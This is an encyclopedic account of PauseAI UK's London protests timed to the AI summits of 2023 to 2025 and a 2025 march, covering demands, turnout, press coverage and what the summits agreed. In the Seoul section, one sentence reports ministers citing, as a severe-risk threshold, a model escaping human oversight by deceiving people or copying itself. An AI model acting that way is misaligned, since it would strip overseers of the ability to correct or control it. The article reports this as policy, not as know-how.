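# PauseAI UK's London protests on PauseAI's international protest days

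## How the international protest days began, and London in October 2023

PauseAI is a volunteer movement that campaigns for a worldwide halt to the training of more powerful AI systems until developers know how to make them safe. Since October 2023 its groups have protested in several countries on shared dates, usually just before or during a government summit on AI. There has been a protest in London every time. The first ones were small gatherings in Westminster, but in February 2026 the British group, PauseAI UK, co-organised a march of around 300 people through King's Cross.

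Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023 and put his job on hold to run it. The release of ChatGPT six months earlier had alarmed him, and he was crying every other day when he first spoke to the magazine WIRED, as Meaker recounts in *Safety First* (2023). According to PauseAI's *About Us* and Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), the movement began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. But the list of past protests that PauseAI kept on its website has a protest outside Google DeepMind in London on 19 to 22 May, before the Brussels protest on 23 May.

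The movement's central demand is an internationally enforced pause on training frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In 2023 organisers wanted the pause to cover systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The fullest recent statement of the demand is in *One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026). Joseph Miller, who directs the British group, describes a treaty under which an international AI Safety Agency would decide when companies could safely develop more powerful systems. He thinks states could enforce it because so few firms make the advanced chips that training requires.

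PauseAI Global, the international body, provides initial funding for new national groups and coordinates activity across countries. PauseAI UK was a division of it in 2023 and only recently became a separate legal entity, in a federation that also includes the French and German groups. PauseAI US is not part of the federation and works with the other groups only informally, although American organisers played a large part in the first international protest day.

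### From two people to Parliament Square

The first London protest was planned as a small event. PauseAI (2023) scheduled two sessions outside Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross and two outside a conference for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI. The organisers hoped for up to 30 people and wanted an informative, even humorous tone. In *Watch out! The robots are coming*, the local reporter Tom Foot (2023) describes meeting two campaigners in King's Cross with a banner and a table of academic papers and chocolate brownies. One was Alistair Stewart, a 27-year-old master's student, who said AI was plausibly a bigger threat to humanity's existence than climate change. The other was Miller, then a 23-year-old AI research engineer, who worried that an AI able to improve itself would set off a rapid feedback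 loop, with each version building a smarter one.

More London protests followed that summer, this time aimed at the government instead of the company. On 29 June PauseAI called volunteers to the Office for AI, a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on Parliament Street. Three weeks earlier the government had announced that it would host the first AI Safety Summit that autumn. It had also created a taskforce on AI safety with £100 million of initial funding, but the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said that the taskforce should also speed up British AI capability. In its press release PauseAI urged him to pause AI development in the UK before the summit, arguing that a national pause would set a precedent and make a global one more likely.

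On 18 July, protesters stood outside the Foreign Office while the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on the threat from AI. PauseAI (2023) now asked the Council to halt the largest training runs worldwide. This was an early example of timing a protest around an official meeting on AI, as the international days would later do.

### How a protest day works

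For an international day, PauseAI publishes a single page with the date, the reasons for protesting and the demands, and groups add their cities to it. The page for October 2023 included an open invitation to anyone whose country was missing. Local organisers do most of the rest. According to PauseAI's guide, they choose a location that suits the message, such as a parliament, a ministry or a company's headquarters, find speakers, make signs and contact journalists a day or two ahead. PauseAI can reimburse printing costs and offers small grants for larger props. It also advises organisers to crop photographs closely to make the crowd look fuller, so photographs alone may give an inflated impression of turnout.

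The protests are linked to summits because a lasting pause needs an agreement between governments. A company that stops training alone loses ground to its rivals, and a country that stops alone may only move the work elsewhere. A summit brings together the people who could start negotiating an agreement. It also gives reporters a reason to write about AI that week, and the guide recommends choosing a date with a relevant event for much the same reason. These reasons applied to the Bletchley Park summit even though it was not a treaty negotiation. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had already called a pause premature and said he did not expect "hard controls" to come out of the meeting.

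### 21 October 2023

The first international protest day fell on a Saturday, eleven days before the summit opened. Protesters in London were to meet at Parliament Square Gardens at 2pm. *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023) previewed the protest for the local press and quoted Stewart at length. It wrongly placed the summit at a secret location in the capital, when it was due at Bletchley Park in Milton Keynes. Besides extinction, Stewart spoke of lost jobs, disinformation, courts using AI in sentencing and governments using it for surveillance. He was slightly more hopeful about politicians than he had been, and thought the British government was taking the subject more seriously than others were, but he saw the protesters' job as saying that this was still not enough.

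Announcements of the protests gave different numbers of countries. Miller, Elmore and Meindertsma (2023) announced seven in *The International PauseAI Protest*. The day before the event, Holly Elmore, an organiser in San Francisco, posted *TOMORROW* (Elmore, 2023) on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. It listed seven locations in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. The press release from PauseAI (2023) gave eight countries, leaving out Boston and adding Jerusalem and Berlin. An earlier list from another group, Campaign for AI Safety (2023), had included Brussels and an unnamed place in Italy. Most likely the line-up kept changing as volunteers came forward or dropped out, in which case Elmore's late count is the best guide. Campaign for AI Safety later confirmed that the protests had taken place, but did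 not say where or how many people came.

Nobody appears to have published a headcount for London. Miller's 2026 post implies that it was under 50, since he writes that as of about a year earlier, the British group's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. A commenter on the post read its turnout chart as showing about 20 people in "Nov 2023", but that date fits the later protest at Bletchley Park better than this one. Miller also says that London has had the largest AI protests of any city since 2023. A participant in San Francisco put the crowd there at 30 to 40, so if Miller's claim holds for 21 October, the protest in Parliament Square drew at least that many people but fewer than 50. That is possible, but if the figure of 20 is for October, London's protest was smaller than San Francisco's.

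PauseAI made demands of three groups. It asked policymakers to stop companies from building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and to apply rules and hardware restrictions before training starts, because a new capability is hard to contain once it exists. It asked companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle, even if competition kept them from stopping alone. Its vaguest request was for the summit's invitees to put safety before economic growth and "be the adult in the room". It did not propose any treaty text or limit on training that a delegate could accept or refuse. The press release was firmer and called on attendees to work towards a ban on creating superintelligent AI. In it, Meindertsma praised Britain for leading on AI safety but complained that its government lacked urgency.

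### The case for protesting, and the replies

Miller, Elmore and Meindertsma had published their reasoning nine days before the event, in a post that consists almost entirely of open questions, which is unusual for a recruiting post. They felt able to answer only one clearly, saying that the risk on the present course is unacceptable. They left open whether a pause would reduce that risk. One difficulty is hardware overhang, in which chips keep improving while training is stopped, so the eventual restart could bring a sudden and dangerous jump in capability. Another concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A pause would help if alignment research mainly needs time, but if researchers can make progress only by studying more advanced systems, it may use up time when it is least useful.

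Miller and colleagues then separated the merits of a pause from the merits of demanding one. Even if a pause would be a mistake, demanding one could be useful by pushing companies to try harder on safety. The demand could also do harm by turning companies against people who worry about extinction, even if a pause would be right. Protests could give politicians public backing to regulate, or make regulation look like a cause for extremists. Miller and colleagues ended the post by noting that readers cannot avoid deciding, since they will either attend or not. That is true, but it gives someone who finds the questions evenly balanced no reason to attend. Just before this, they suggested more persuasively that the protests may really be about showing how serious the danger is. If so, a protest can be worthwhile even if a pause is the wrong policy.

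Elmore's announcement was more direct and drew sharper replies. She argued that money and research cannot replace physical presence, because people instinctively grasp concern when they see others turn up. One reader called protest a "symmetric weapon", meaning that it works as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right. The same reader objected that movements lock their members into positions, so that if slowing AI proved to be a mistake, protesters would find it hard to say so. The reader added that posters strip out nuance, that everyone had already heard of the problem, and that people with a background in AI safety would do more good by reading and running experiments.

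Another commenter disputed the last claim. In this person's experience, even well-read people outside the technology world knew of extinction risk only from fiction, and those who met the academic arguments without seeing anyone angry concluded that nobody really believed them. This is a good answer on awareness, but it does not address the worry about lock-in, which is most serious for a group with its policy in its name. Miller has since defended the name, treating the lock-in as a safeguard against the temptation to water down the demand.

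*Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, a conversation between Elmore and a maker of AI safety videos, also covered the argument about slogans. Some readers thought the public understands that a placard is not a complete argument. Others feared that a crude message would lose the movement the support of AI engineers and produce only token policies. One reader asked why China or Russia would not use a Western pause to get ahead. PauseAI's answer is the international agreement, so the objection is strongest against the national pause it had requested in June.

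One reader had the opposite complaint and hesitated to share Elmore's post with seasoned activists, expecting them to find a halt at GPT-4 far too weak and to ask why the protesters did not want GPT-4 itself deleted.

Elmore put her expenses at about $2,000 per protest, not counting her salary. The participant who had estimated the San Francisco crowd replied that the protesters' time was the main expense, and that valuing it at $100 an hour or more brought the total above $10,000. Elmore doubted that many of them had given up useful work to be there. The participant guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 passers-by had noticed the protest over two hours, and found them fairly sympathetic. But about 80 per cent of the protesters were people the participant already knew from the Bay Area's rationalist, effective altruist and AI safety circles. The protest had not yet started an independent movement,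 and the participant thought most of its value lay in the chance that it would grow into something much larger.

There was little firm evidence either way. PauseAI asserts in its guide that protests often shift opinion and policy and that peaceful ones do not backfire. *Go Mobilize*, a study from the same month by a participant in several AI protests, draws on the history of campaigns against genetically modified crops and acknowledges that little research existed on AI protest groups themselves.

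### Bletchley Park, 1 November

The protest at the summit itself was separate from the international day. It took place at a single site on Wednesday 1 November, and PauseAI lists it separately. PauseAI reused the October demands word for word but introduced them with a blunter call for an "immediate and indefinite pause" on frontier AI research and development (PauseAI, 2023).

Rowley (2023), in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, describes the protesters in heavy rain outside high metal fences, with police on foot, bicycles and horseback. Their placards read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". One protester, Kabir Kumar, said he wanted his eight-year-old sister to live to become an adult, and doubted that the summit would do enough to protect her. New Scientist covered the protest. PauseAI's own list of its milestones begins with Bletchley Park and omits the international day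 eleven days earlier.

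## May 2024: outside the technology ministry before the Seoul summit

The second international protest day was Monday 13 May 2024, eight days before the opening of the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to Bletchley Park. In London, about 20 people stood outside DSIT. Gordon (2024) reported in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, an article for TIME magazine, that they chanted "stop the race, it's not safe" and "whose future? Our future". Anthony Bailey held a sign that read "The human race is Russian roulette", a pun on the race between AI companies.

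The three protesters in Gordon's report had different complaints. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate who gave a speech, objected to how AI companies treated their workers and accused them of "literally stealing" other people's work to put into their models. He thought this record showed that the companies could not be trusted.

Tara Steele, a freelance writer of blogs and search-engine copy, had seen demand for freelance work fall sharply since ChatGPT came out. She loved writing and found the change sad. But she said she was protesting mainly because of the danger from future models, which leading researchers and the heads of AI companies had warned about. She thought those warnings were not reaching the public.

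Bailey accepted that new AI systems could bring benefits. But he worried that the systems people could most easily lose control of might also be the most profitable, so companies would naturally build them unless persuaded of the danger.

In October Alistair Stewart had also mentioned lost jobs alongside extinction, but Steele was describing her own trade. The pause she wanted would have left ChatGPT in use, so it would have done little to bring her work back. Futerman's complaint about stolen work fits the demand better, because he used it as evidence of how the companies would behave with more dangerous systems. Experts were more divided than Steele's remarks might suggest. Gordon notes that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers known as the godfathers of deep learning, had publicly warned of a risk of extinction. The third, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist,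 thought people were exploiting fear of the technology.

### Why a ministry, and what the protesters wanted from it

DSIT was an obvious place to protest. Britain was co-hosting the summit with South Korea, and DSIT was joint host of the ministers' meeting on 22 May, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. PauseAI wrote on its website that it aimed to persuade "the few powerful individuals (ministers)" going to the summit to be "the adults in the room", as quoted in DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024). In London, that meant Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, who headed DSIT.

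When PauseAI protested at the same department in June 2023, it asked for a national pause. Its main demand was now a global pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. According to Gordon, development could resume only if companies first let others thoroughly evaluate their models for safety.

PauseAI's requests to the summit were more specific than in October, when it had mostly asked the guests to put safety before economic growth. It now wanted the summit's main goal to be an international AI safety agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes. DailyAI pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested something similar. PauseAI also wanted a treaty. PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* calls the declaration signed at Bletchley Park an important first step but "far from enough", because it did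 not bind anyone to pause.

PauseAI modelled the treaty on the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001, which covers toxic pollutants that persist in the environment. Both are encouraging examples of states agreeing to give up something useful, but scientists could already measure the harm those substances caused. DailyAI raised a similar difficulty about protest campaigns, arguing that world leaders accept the dangers of nuclear weapons and climate change more widely than those of future AI.

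The summit's format also didn't suit PauseAI's request. PauseAI suggested that delegates spend a few days learning about AI before negotiating, starting with neural networks and going on to the difficulty of making a superintelligence safe. The Seoul summit lasted two days, and the heads of government took part only by video. PauseAI knew that South Korea was planning a "mini virtual summit", so it probably saw a treaty more as a long-term goal than as something to expect that month.

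On the day of the protests, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which DailyAI described as a faster and more powerful version of GPT-4. The proposed ban on training anything "more powerful than GPT-4" would have needed a way to decide whether a model like GPT-4o exceeded that limit.

### London and the other cities

Gordon counted protests in thirteen countries, including the United States, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. DailyAI counted fourteen cities and named New York, London, Sydney and São Paulo. Both counts can be right only if one country had protests in two cities and the others had one each. The United States had two, in New York and San Francisco, and a third American group had planned to join in Portland, Oregon, which would bring the total to fifteen cities. Either the Portland protest did not go ahead or one of the counts is slightly off. Both counts probably came from PauseAI, since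 no reporter could have checked every city.

A small group took part in Portland. In Portland Effective Altruism and Rationality's *PauseAI Protest* (2024), the organisers invited people to make signs in the lobby of an apartment building, march to a central square, protest there for an hour and march back for a debrief and optional drinks. They asked everyone to follow PauseAI's code of conduct, which requires nonviolence and obeying the law. As in San Francisco the previous autumn, the participants came from an existing circle of effective altruists and rationalists.

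San Francisco is the only other city with a published headcount. About a dozen protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters that morning, according to KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause in Risky Frontier*. Their signs were aimed at engineers rather than ministers, with messages such as "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience" and "When in doubt, pause". Liron Shapira, a spokesperson for PauseAI, told KQED that AI companies were only a few steps from systems that exceed human intelligence and that nobody would know how to control them. He linked the protest to the Seoul summit, where he hoped regulators would establish that companies have no right to release ever more advanced AI on their own authority.

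London therefore had the larger of the two crowds. This fits Joseph Miller's claim that London has had the biggest AI protests of any city since 2023, although two headcounts are too few to confirm it.

The protest day took place in about twice as many places as the seven planned for October 2023, but there is no sign that individual protests grew. San Francisco's turnout fell from an estimated 30 to 40 people to about a dozen, perhaps partly because the October protest was on a Saturday and this one was on a Monday morning. London's October turnout is too uncertain to compare. If the other cities in DailyAI's count had crowds between San Francisco's and London's in size, roughly 170 to 280 people protested worldwide. The total may well have been lower, since these two cities have unusually large communities of people who work on AI safety.

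Some of the protests also had little connection to the summit they were meant to influence. Brazil had opted out of it, as KQED noted, so the protesters in São Paulo had no attending minister to persuade. The London protest, by contrast, was outside the technology ministry of the UK, which co-hosted the summit.

### Press coverage

TIME, DailyAI and KQED all covered the day, and PauseAI's press page lists a WIRED article about it. Gordon, who worked in TIME's London bureau, interviewed people at the London protest and photographed it. DailyAI mentioned London only in its list of cities and took its quotations from PauseAI's website and a post on X. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, covered only that city.

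British newspapers seem to have given the protest little coverage. The UK section of PauseAI's press page lists local reports on the 2023 protests at Google DeepMind and Bletchley Park and on the February 2025 protest, but none for May 2024. However, the page also omits Gordon's article, which was probably the most prominent report from London that day, so it could be missing a British report too.

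The main benefit to the London group of joining an international day was probably Gordon's article. Its headline was about protesters around the world, and 20 people outside a ministry would have been a much weaker story without the other twelve countries. Gordon used the protest to explain the case for worrying about AI to a general audience. The article cites a report commissioned by the US government, which warned that advanced AI could destabilise global security in ways that recall the arrival of nuclear weapons. Steele had complained that such warnings did not reach the public, and the protest helped bring this one to TIME's readers.

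Miller recalls in *One year of PauseAI UK* that he largely ran the British group by himself until mid-2025. The shared day also saved him work, because he could use a date, demands and a press message that others had already prepared.

A local protest could also attract reporters. PauseAI's press page lists seven outlets that covered a protest at OpenAI's San Francisco office in February 2024, including Bloomberg and Japan's NHK. It lists fewer for the whole May protest day. The February protest targeted a famous company over a specific grievance, OpenAI's work with the military. In May, KQED's story about a dozen protesters led with OpenAI's product launch in the headline. A well-known opponent or a piece of company news may therefore help a protest get coverage as much as adding a dozen cities would.

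Coverage was also only a step towards PauseAI's aim of influencing ministers, and none of the three reports mentions a response from DSIT or from anyone going to Seoul.

### What the summit agreed

The summit opened on 21 May with a video meeting of leaders, chaired by Rishi Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol. Ministers met in Seoul the next day. Far fewer people attended than at Bletchley Park, which Semafor took as a sign of waning interest in safety. CSIS thought lower attendance was to be expected at a "mini summit", but saw some merit in the criticism that adding innovation and inclusivity to the agenda had diluted the focus on safety.

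Before the summit, Joep Meindertsma said that the 22 people in the room in Seoul were the only ones with the power to stop the race, and that the world needed a treaty. The summit did not produce a treaty, and none of its agreements called for a pause.

The best-known result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by 16 AI companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai among the signatories. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, if it had not already, explaining how it would measure the risks of its most capable models. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, Donelan described the commitments as setting thresholds of risk beyond which companies would not release their models. More companies had joined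 by February 2025.

This came closer than anything else agreed in Seoul to what the protesters had wanted, because it accepted that some models might be too dangerous to release. But PauseAI wanted governments to stop training first and make companies prove that it was safe to continue. Under the commitments, companies could keep training while they wrote their own frameworks, and no regulator could enforce the promises.

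An earlier agreement gave some reason to doubt the Seoul commitments. At Bletchley Park, four leading developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the department said the agreements "speak for themselves" and called the commitments a historic first. Bengio also welcomed them, but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported. In 2025, PauseAI accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and protested outside Google DeepMind.

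Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union also said they would work out shared thresholds for when a model poses severe risks. Their two examples were a model substantially helping someone to make chemical or biological weapons, and a model escaping human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. The second is close to what Bailey feared. But the ministers agreed only to develop proposals for discussion before the next summit, in France. China took part in the talks but did not sign, which was a serious gap for anyone hoping for a worldwide pause.

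Ten countries and the European Union also backed a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain and the United States had announced the first two at the time of the Bletchley Park summit, and Japan, South Korea and Canada were planning their own. The network fell short of the agency that PauseAI wanted. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) expresses a "shared ambition" to build the network and mentions sharing information about models "as appropriate", but it does not give the institutes power to inspect a company or stop a training run.

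There is no evidence that the protests influenced any of these agreements. The safety institutes and pre-release model testing were already on the agenda at Bletchley Park, and officials usually settle most of a summit's wording well before the final week. The next summit looked even less promising for PauseAI's demands because French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris.

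## February 2025: Parliament Square during the Paris summit

The third round of international protests lasted five days, from 7 to 11 February 2025. France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on the last two days. PauseAI groups picked the dates that suited them: Melbourne chose Saturday, London chose Sunday, and New York planned events for Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. The longer window made it easier for volunteers to take part, but meant the groups no longer all protested at once.

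### What PauseAI wanted from Paris

PauseAI, which had asked for a treaty and an international agency before the Seoul summit, began this time by criticising the agenda. The French organisers had planned the summit around five themes: jobs, trust in AI, AI for the public good, international governance, and culture and innovation. PauseAI objected in *Next International Protest* that this left "very little time" for safety.

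Policy researchers noticed the same change. CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, described a shift from an exclusive focus on safety to AI adoption, which the summit's new name already made clear. "Exclusive" is an overstatement, since the Seoul agenda had included innovation and inclusivity. RUSI, in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, compared France's plans to the annual UN climate conferences. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, whereas 29 governments had sent representatives to Bletchley Park.

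The programme still covered safety under "trust in AI", where the organisers planned to discuss the International AI Safety Report. The report grew out of the Bletchley Park summit and had come out on 29 January. PauseAI Australia, in *AI Safety Protest, Melbourne, Australia (by PauseAI)*, told supporters that the organisers had "succumbed to lobbying pressures", but gave no evidence. France had its own motive because it was using the summit to attract investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced that private investors had pledged nearly €110 billion for AI in the country.

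PauseAI made three requests of the delegates. It wanted governments to work on treaties and regulations against serious and existential risks, which would also rein in the companies racing to build more capable systems. It also wanted countries to share what they had learned about reducing the danger, and to plan international bodies to enforce the rules. The invitation to the Swedish protest, *International Paris AI Summit Protest for AI Safety (Stockholm, Sweden)*, added that these bodies would need enough resources and authority to be effective.

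None of the three requests mentions a pause, and a treaty that only required companies to test their models would arguably have met all of them. The requests were therefore easier for a delegate to accept than the demands of May 2024, but they also hid PauseAI's actual aim.

Joep Meindertsma was more explicit with the Australian press. *'Most Dangerous Technology Ever'* (Swan, 2025) reported a demand for a treaty to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then almost two years old. Companies had already trained stronger models. PauseAI's protest page instead set the limit at "the most advanced AI" of the day. That limit would have allowed a company to train another model as good as the ones it was already selling, which the GPT-4 limit would have prohibited.

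### About 20 people in Westminster

On Sunday 9 February, around 20 people met in Parliament Square, which had also been the meeting point in October 2023. Jones described the protest in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*, published the following Friday in Westminster Extra, a local newspaper. The protesters called for an "AI Pause Treaty" and for safety regulations that would keep AI under democratic control.

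Joseph Miller, who co-hosted the protest, told Jones that "governments are racing ahead with no consent from society". He thought people generally felt they had no control over how these developments would affect their future.

This argument may appeal to people who doubt that AI could cause extinction, because they can also object to a few companies and ministers deciding for everyone. But it is a more direct argument for giving the public a say than for a pause, because the public, if asked, might choose to continue AI development under stricter rules.

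Miller also wanted Britain to lead internationally on AI safety, especially as its AI Safety Institute was the biggest in the world. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, did not go to Paris. According to Jones, a draft of the summit's statement had leaked the week before and showed very little progress on safety regulation.

Jones's short article seems to be the only published account of the London protest. It included a photograph of the group in the square and quoted only Miller. Nobody appears to have recorded the chants, the wording of the signs or the names of any speakers. In May 2024, Gordon interviewed three protesters in a crowd of the same size, and TIME published the story internationally.

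### Eighteen places on a list

PauseAI listed protests in 18 places in 16 countries, compared with the 13 countries Gordon counted in May 2024. Three were in Norway (Oslo, Kristiansand and Trondheim) and three in central Africa (Kinshasa, Brazzaville and N'Djaména). The list did not include San Francisco, the only city besides London with a published headcount from the earlier protest days. It had no Dutch city either, although Meindertsma had founded PauseAI in Utrecht.

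PauseAI drew up the list in advance to recruit protesters, so it shows only where volunteers intended to protest. It still listed the details for Zürich and Milan as forthcoming. In its history of the movement, PauseAI says the February protests were larger than those of May 2024 and credits them with "adding Kenya and DRC to the mix", but Kenya was not among the 18 places listed. A Kenyan group may have joined late, or PauseAI may have misremembered.

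The protests also varied in form. The plan for *International Paris AI Summit Protest (Victoria, Canada)* was to meet at a fountain for brochures, pizza and sign-making, take a group photograph, and then hold a silent candlelit vigil for people with any fear about the future, including war, asteroids and aliens. In Copenhagen, the organiser offered printed signs to everyone who registered and dinner afterwards at the Danish group's expense.

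Berlin's invitation, Jacobsen's *AI-Safety Protest Berlin*, was more conventional, repeating the complaint about the agenda and the call for global treaties. PauseAI NYC's *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)* invited people to the Puck Building in Manhattan and opened with present dangers such as deepfakes, biased algorithms and environmental damage. A list like this can attract people who care little about superintelligence. The organisers planned to return to the building on Tuesday.

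None of these cities has a published headcount. The day before the Melbourne protest, Swan, the technology editor of The Age and The Sydney Morning Herald, reported that a dozen people had registered. PauseAI Australia's event page shows 13 people as having gone, though that figure probably counts registrations. A later PauseAI progress report confirms that the protest took place. On these numbers, London probably drew a larger crowd than Melbourne, but Melbourne had much better coverage. Swan wrote a full article, which also covered Google's decision that week to stop ruling out military and surveillance uses of its AI, and the rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

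In the article, Meindertsma said leaders should act on "the small chance that things can go very wrong, very soon". Even a small chance of losing everyone may justify an expensive precaution, but his argument needs some reason to think the chance is more than negligible. He pointed out that the three most cited AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, had all said that AI could lead to human extinction. Choosing researchers by citations helped his case because it left out Yann LeCun, who disagrees.

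Michael Huang, a PauseAI supporter in Melbourne, wanted global regulation and more research into whether AI could be made safe, followed by a worldwide moratorium if it could not. PauseAI's treaty would instead stop training first. Huang's version is easier to defend to someone who is unsure about the danger, but it would let companies continue training while researchers looked for an answer.

In a later petition, PauseAI Australia traced its beginnings to Huang's Melbourne protest, which inspired Peter Horniak to found a group in Canberra. Huang and Horniak now direct PauseAI Australia together.

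Less is known about Paris than about the other protest locations. PauseAI put it first on its list, but no report of PauseAI's own protest there seems to exist. Other groups also opposed the summit. In a press release, AGAIP (2025), a student assembly opposed to industrial society, said its members had blocked a university building on 7 February. It called a rally for that Sunday outside the Grand Palais, where the summit was to take place. heise online, in *France*, reported that civil rights activists and trade unions had formed a coalition called Hiatus to resist AI. Parisians could therefore choose from several groups protesting against the summit, most of them less concerned with superintelligence than PauseAI was.

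### Why London's protest stayed small

In 2026, a reader asked Miller about the low turnout in February 2025. He called it an anomaly, saying he had been busy and had put far less work into this protest than into others. In his experience, attendance always depended strongly on how much work went into organising.

His explanation is plausible. Miller was running PauseAI UK largely by himself, and he only began spending most of his time on it later that year. Adding more cities could not make up for this, since a new group in Trondheim did not bring anyone to Westminster. PauseAI's shared page gave London a date and a set of demands, but someone still had to persuade people to come. The Paris summit was also a weaker occasion for a London protest than the Seoul summit had been, because Britain was no longer a co-host. On the other hand, the February protest was on a Sunday, which should have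 been easier for most people than the Monday of the May protest.

The claim that the turnout was an anomaly is harder to accept. Gordon and Jones each reported a London crowd of about 20, so by their figures February's turnout matched the previous May's. It looks unusually low only to someone who expected growth, as Miller did. He was also raising money when he replied, and growing protests were part of his case to donors. Still, the explanation was unflattering to PauseAI UK because it showed how much the group depended on him.

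The link between work and attendance may exist partly because organisers probably work hardest on protests that already look promising. If turnout mostly reflects the organiser's effort, a crowd of 20 is weak evidence of how worried Londoners were, as a large crowd would be.

PauseAI UK held a protest in a month when its main organiser, Miller, had little time, so it probably had a core of supporters who would come without much persuasion. But it seems to have lacked someone to take over recruitment when Miller was busy. This is a bigger problem for summit protests, because the host government chooses the date and a local organiser cannot wait for a quieter month.

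### The declaration Britain did not sign

On 11 February the summit ended with a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which 60 countries signed, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The signatories promised to make AI more accessible and its development transparent, safe and trustworthy, and named sustainability as a priority.

The summit statement gave PauseAI almost nothing of what it wanted. In *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of university seminar slides, Knott found nothing concrete in the statement about AI risks or safety, and no mention of the International AI Safety Report. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources described it more favourably in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, presenting it as building on the declarations from Bletchley Park and Seoul.

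Some critics were disappointed for other reasons. Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote *AI Action Summit in Paris* for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems. They objected to the money and energy going into ever larger models and to the power this gave a few companies. They too wanted governments to stop encouraging companies to build bigger models, though they did not call for a pause.

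China, which had declined to sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain did not. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Downing Street denied following the Trump administration and said it had acted in the national interest.

The British government told the BBC that it agreed with much of the declaration, but objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. It had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

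The government's stated objections were close to PauseAI's own. The protesters also thought the summit had avoided the hardest questions and failed to plan for international enforcement. But the government did not call for a pause or say what stronger wording it would have accepted. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, found it hard to tell what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal as a chance to keep working closely with American partners. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal could undercut Britain's reputation as a leader on safe AI. Two days earlier, Miller had asked the government to take up that role.

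In July, a member of the House of Lords asked about the refusal. Twycross (2025), a culture minister, repeated the government's two objections almost word for word in her written reply. She said the government still intended to introduce AI legislation, designed to encourage innovation and "minimise burden on businesses".

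## London's larger marches in 2025 and 2026, and the dispute over growth

PauseAI's next large London protest, on Monday 30 June 2025, was not a response to a summit. Supporters gathered outside Google DeepMind in King's Cross, where two campaigners had begun the London protests in 2023, and accused Google of breaking a promise it had made in Seoul.

At the Seoul summit, Google had pledged in writing to test its models rigorously and to be open about whether outsiders, including governments, took part. According to PauseAI (2025), the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a testing report, published a thin one a month later, and refused to tell Fortune whether any government had been involved. PauseAI asked Google to define when a model counts as deployed, set dates for its safety reports, and name the agencies and outside groups testing each model. PauseAI still described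 a moratorium as its ultimate goal, but Google could have met all these requests without stopping any training. Although the summit had not produced a treaty, protesters could use the written pledge against Google a year later.

The protesters staged a mock trial on the doorstep. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* quotes Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia and thought AI companies should face the same regulation as a meat packer or a hairdresser. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was committed to developing AI safely and kept updating its testing and reporting.

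Bergman had probably come for PauseCon, a weekend of training for volunteers that ended with the protest. PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025* (2025) offered accommodation for up to 50 people. The speakers included Tara Steele, now director of the Safe AI for Children Alliance and presumably the freelance writer who had stood outside DSIT the year before. There is no evidence that PauseAI groups protested elsewhere that day. Volunteers in many countries had protested at home on the international protest days, but this time some travelled to London.

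Foot's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* reports that the organisers expected more than 100 people, and PauseAI's event page shows 100 registrations. Fewer came. A reader of Joseph Miller's 2026 post about PauseAI UK put the turnout at about 75, while Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes it as "just a few dozen". Miller says about 60 volunteers from around the world attended the conference. If most of them joined the protest, they made up most of the crowd, and the turnout is a poor guide to support in London.

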